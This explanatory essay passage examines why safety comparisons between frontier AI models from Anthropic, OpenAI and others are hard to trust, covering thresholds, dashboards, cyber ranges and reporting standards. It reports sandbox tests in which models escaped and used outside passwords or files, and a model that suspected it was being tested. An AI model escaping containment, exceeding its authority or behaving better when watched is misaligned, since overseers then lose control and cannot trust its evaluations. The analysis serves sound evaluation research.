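A product name can also cover more than one model. According to Help Net Security, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the cyber requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. An outsider who ran a biology test through Fable 5.2 would partly be measuring Opus 5.

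Safeguards can differ between tests in the same system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Comparing either result with figures for a rival's finished product would make Opus 5.5 look worse than the product customers get.

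Comparisons of bad tendencies also work better within a company than between companies. Anthropic tested five models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
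| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios, which is too small to show that Mythos 5.2 is better. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, so some of its improvement may not carry over to real use.

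In a related test from the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI checked whether the model would leave a honeypot (a tempting target planted by testers) alone while working on difficult hacking problems. In another, based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority. The difference between 0 and 3.1 doesn't justify ranking it above Mythos 5.2, because the two companies set different tasks and may have counted different actions as overstepping.

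### Thresholds that do not match

Anthropic and OpenAI define their lower biology thresholds in almost the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The High threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework also concerns helping people with basic training create a known threat.

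The upper thresholds differ more. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. It reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without people. A model that greatly helped a leading virologist but could not replace one might therefore reach Critical but not CB-2.

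The companies' thresholds differ even more for AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, while Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its own threshold. OpenAI's level is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of development caused by AI. A company could give all its researchers such an assistant without doubling its pace, for example because experiments still had to wait for computing time. These results therefore do not show that OpenAI's model is better at AI research than Anthropic's.

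Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion because METR had just estimated that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as before. But the estimate is for a later internal model, and METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was better at AI research than the released one. He considers the models close enough for his criticism to stand, which seems reasonable. Still, matching a result to a threshold is hard even within one company.

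*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found vague thresholds across the industry in 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and several companies measured risk relative to their competitors.

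If one company defines "severe" as 100 deaths and another as 10,000, both can report finding no severe risk, and readers can't tell from these reports which model is safer. The companies' frameworks could be much clearer without new research, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

These scores show whether companies had made written commitments, not how good the commitments were or whether companies kept them, so they don't rank models by safety. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its score may not describe its current rules.

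### The Systemic Risk Index

Outsiders can avoid these differences by running the same tests on every laboratory's models. Emmerson and colleagues did this for the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard released in September 2026. It covers 18 models from nine companies and uses 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the Code's four risks.

Each model first answers a question in its original form, but that answer does not count towards the score because the model may have seen the question in training. The researchers then reword the question, make its tone more formal or more casual, change how it frames the request, and ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also put the request into a longer workplace scenario with invented documents. The average score uses all these results, while the worst-case score averages only the lowest result for each question.

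Switching from the average to the worst case, which costs the models 14 to 37 points, also changes their order:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |

Gemma and Llama look equally safe on average, but Llama is much less consistent. Suppose two models are asked five versions of every question, and each gives a failing answer 10 per cent of the time. If one model fails every version of a tenth of the questions, its worst-case failure rate, the share of questions on which it fails at least one version, is also 10 per cent. If the other model's failures are independent, that rate is about 41 per cent, so an attacker who can reword requests would succeed on many more questions.

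Worst-case scores are comparable only if every model faces the same number of versions of each question, since each extra version is another chance to fail. The versions must also ask for the same thing. A reviewer who checked a sample without knowing the results judged that 83 per cent of the versions preserved the original harm, but only 67 per cent of those on manipulation did. Some of the apparent inconsistency on manipulation may therefore come from changes in what the questions asked.

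Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded responses to questions that had no fixed answer. Those companies also have the best overall grades on the dashboard, so a reader might suspect favouritism. Strong favouritism seems unlikely because the AI graders agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, though that comparison covered fewer than 100 answers.

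The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's ability should count against it. The formula is:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a general capability score from the company Artificial Analysis, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The result depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on capability at w = 1, where the least capable model ranks first regardless of its safety score.

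Suppose model A has s = 75 and c = 58, and model B has s = 60 and c = 30. At w = 0, A leads by 75 to 60. At w = 0.5, the scores are:

- Model A: √(75 × 42) ≈ 56
- Model B: √(60 × 70) ≈ 65

The lead changes at a weight of about 0.3, even though the models stay the same. The weight reflects how much danger the user thinks comes from ability itself. A low weight makes sense when assessing how a hosted chatbot responds to harmful requests. A higher weight makes more sense for a model whose parameters are published, because users can remove its safeguards.

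The result also depends on the scale of the capability index. If Artificial Analysis introduced harder questions and both capability scores halved, to 29 and 15, A would be back in front at w = 0.5, by 73 to 71. A test update could therefore reverse the ranking even if the user had chosen the weight carefully. For comparing biology or hacking risks, a score for that specific capability would be a better choice for c.

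Emmerson and colleagues let 21 people explore the dashboard, then asked what they understood. Twenty said they knew what a score represented, but only 10 said they knew what it did not represent. The participants judged their own understanding, so fewer may have actually understood. Readers can easily remember a B+ for systemic risk but miss that it comes from public benchmark questions rather than weeks of attacks by experts.

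### Ways to make results comparable

The easiest way to improve comparisons is for laboratories to follow shared reporting rules. STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, specifies what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests so that others can judge the tests' rigor. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and includes a three-page template. With complete reports, a reader could fill in every row of a table like the one above and see which rows match. The rows would still differ wherever the companies had used different methods.

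Laboratories can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. This puts both companies' models through the same test and exposes choices that the test's designer may take for granted. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more mistakes. Which company looks better depends on whether the score penalises refusals. The main drawback is that a laboratory may be less able to get the best results from a rival's models than from its own.

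Government institutes can measure how much results depend on the tester by testing the same model. In 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Suppose three institutes give one model scores of 62, 68 and 71. A five-point gap between two companies' models, each tested by a different team, would then be weak evidence that the models differ. Joint exercises are too slow to repeat for every release, but they help readers judge how large a gap has to be before it deserves attention.

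Having one outside tester examine every model removes most differences in method. AISI, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its newest cyber range, which has stronger security than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168.

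GPT-6 Astra solved every run it completed, but it may not have completed every run it started. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, so AISI's result does not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra. The large gap between both models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much more convincing.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also describes OpenAI's two new models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be right, since AISI tested Mythos Preview in April on an easier range, but a direct comparison would need Mythos Preview's result on the new range, Zero Energy. All these tests had the cyber safeguards switched off, so they compare the models' abilities rather than the products. An official at Britain's National Cyber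 Security Centre added that the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Public benchmarks such as AILuminate can cover far more models than an institute with a few dozen testers. AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent by comparing how many harmful answers they give with how many a reference system gives, although a system must give almost no harmful answers to earn Excellent. When the benchmark launched in December 2024, the highest grade any system received was Very Good. The results are comparable because the prompts and grading are fixed, but they are weak evidence of how a system would respond to a persistent attacker or behave as an agent with tools.

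The best combination is probably complete reporting for every test, plus one or two outside testers for the most dangerous abilities. Public benchmarks can cover the many models that no institute has time to examine, and occasional joint exercises can show whether the outside testers agree.

### What uniformity costs

When every company takes the same test, there is more to gain from cheating on it, and a leaked question makes every later comparison that uses it unreliable. AILuminate publishes half of its roughly 24,000 prompts for practice and keeps the other half hidden for official grading. This helps, but developers can still train their models to handle the same kinds of prompt without making them safer elsewhere. Replacing some of the hidden questions each year would make this harder. Testers would need to run the old and new questions side by side for a while to keep scores comparable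 across years.

Using the same test at every company also means that they can all miss the same danger. Suppose five companies use five different tests, each with a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger that all their models share. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five companies overlook it is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 5 if they all use the same test. Real tests overlap, so the benefit of variety is smaller, but it is still a good reason for companies to keep some tests of their own.

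Tests that send a model one prompt at a time probably miss some of its behavior. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. If every company used a single-prompt benchmark as its main measure, all of them could improve their scores without making their models any safer in long conversations.

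Relying on one outside tester creates a different problem, because the tester may be denied access to a model. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, its director told a parliamentary committee that it had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, but without Mythos 5.1 it could not compare the two companies' strongest new models on the same ranges, which would have been very useful.

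Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to the companies' 22 September launches, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The United States argued that it should be able to secure its own systems before sharing the models with its partners. That concern is reasonable for models that can hack, but it makes a test intended for everyone depend on one government's consent.

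The restriction did not last long. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal of the American policy, while The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. In November, AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Narayan warned that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

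If an outside tester has no result for a model, the comparison should show that result as missing. If companies could submit only the models they expected to do well, the ranking would favour the most selective company. It would also help if institutes in several countries could run the same test ranges, so that one refusal did not end the comparison.

### Before accepting that model A is safer than model B

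A reader should ask for at least the following:

- **A named risk.** Model A may be harder to use for weapons and more likely to overstep its instructions. Without a named risk, "safer" cannot be checked.
- **The exact versions and safeguards.** For a claim about products, testers should have used both models as customers get them. For a claim about ability, both should have had their safeguards off.
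- **The same tasks and counting rules.** This includes how testers counted refusals, cheating and unfinished runs. If the harnesses differed, there should also be a result with a common one.
- **The same opportunity to fail.** Both models should have had the same number of attempts and the same computing budget, with worst-case results as well as averages.
- **A gap larger than chance.** If A fails 6 of 200 tests and B fails 10 of 200, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in B's favour to 6 in A's. That does not support a ranking.
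- **A grader and at least one test from outside both companies.** The outside tester should say who paid for the work, and which models it asked for and did not receive.
- **A ranking that survives reasonable changes.** If a slightly different weight or grading rule puts B ahead, the honest conclusion is that the evidence does not separate the two models.
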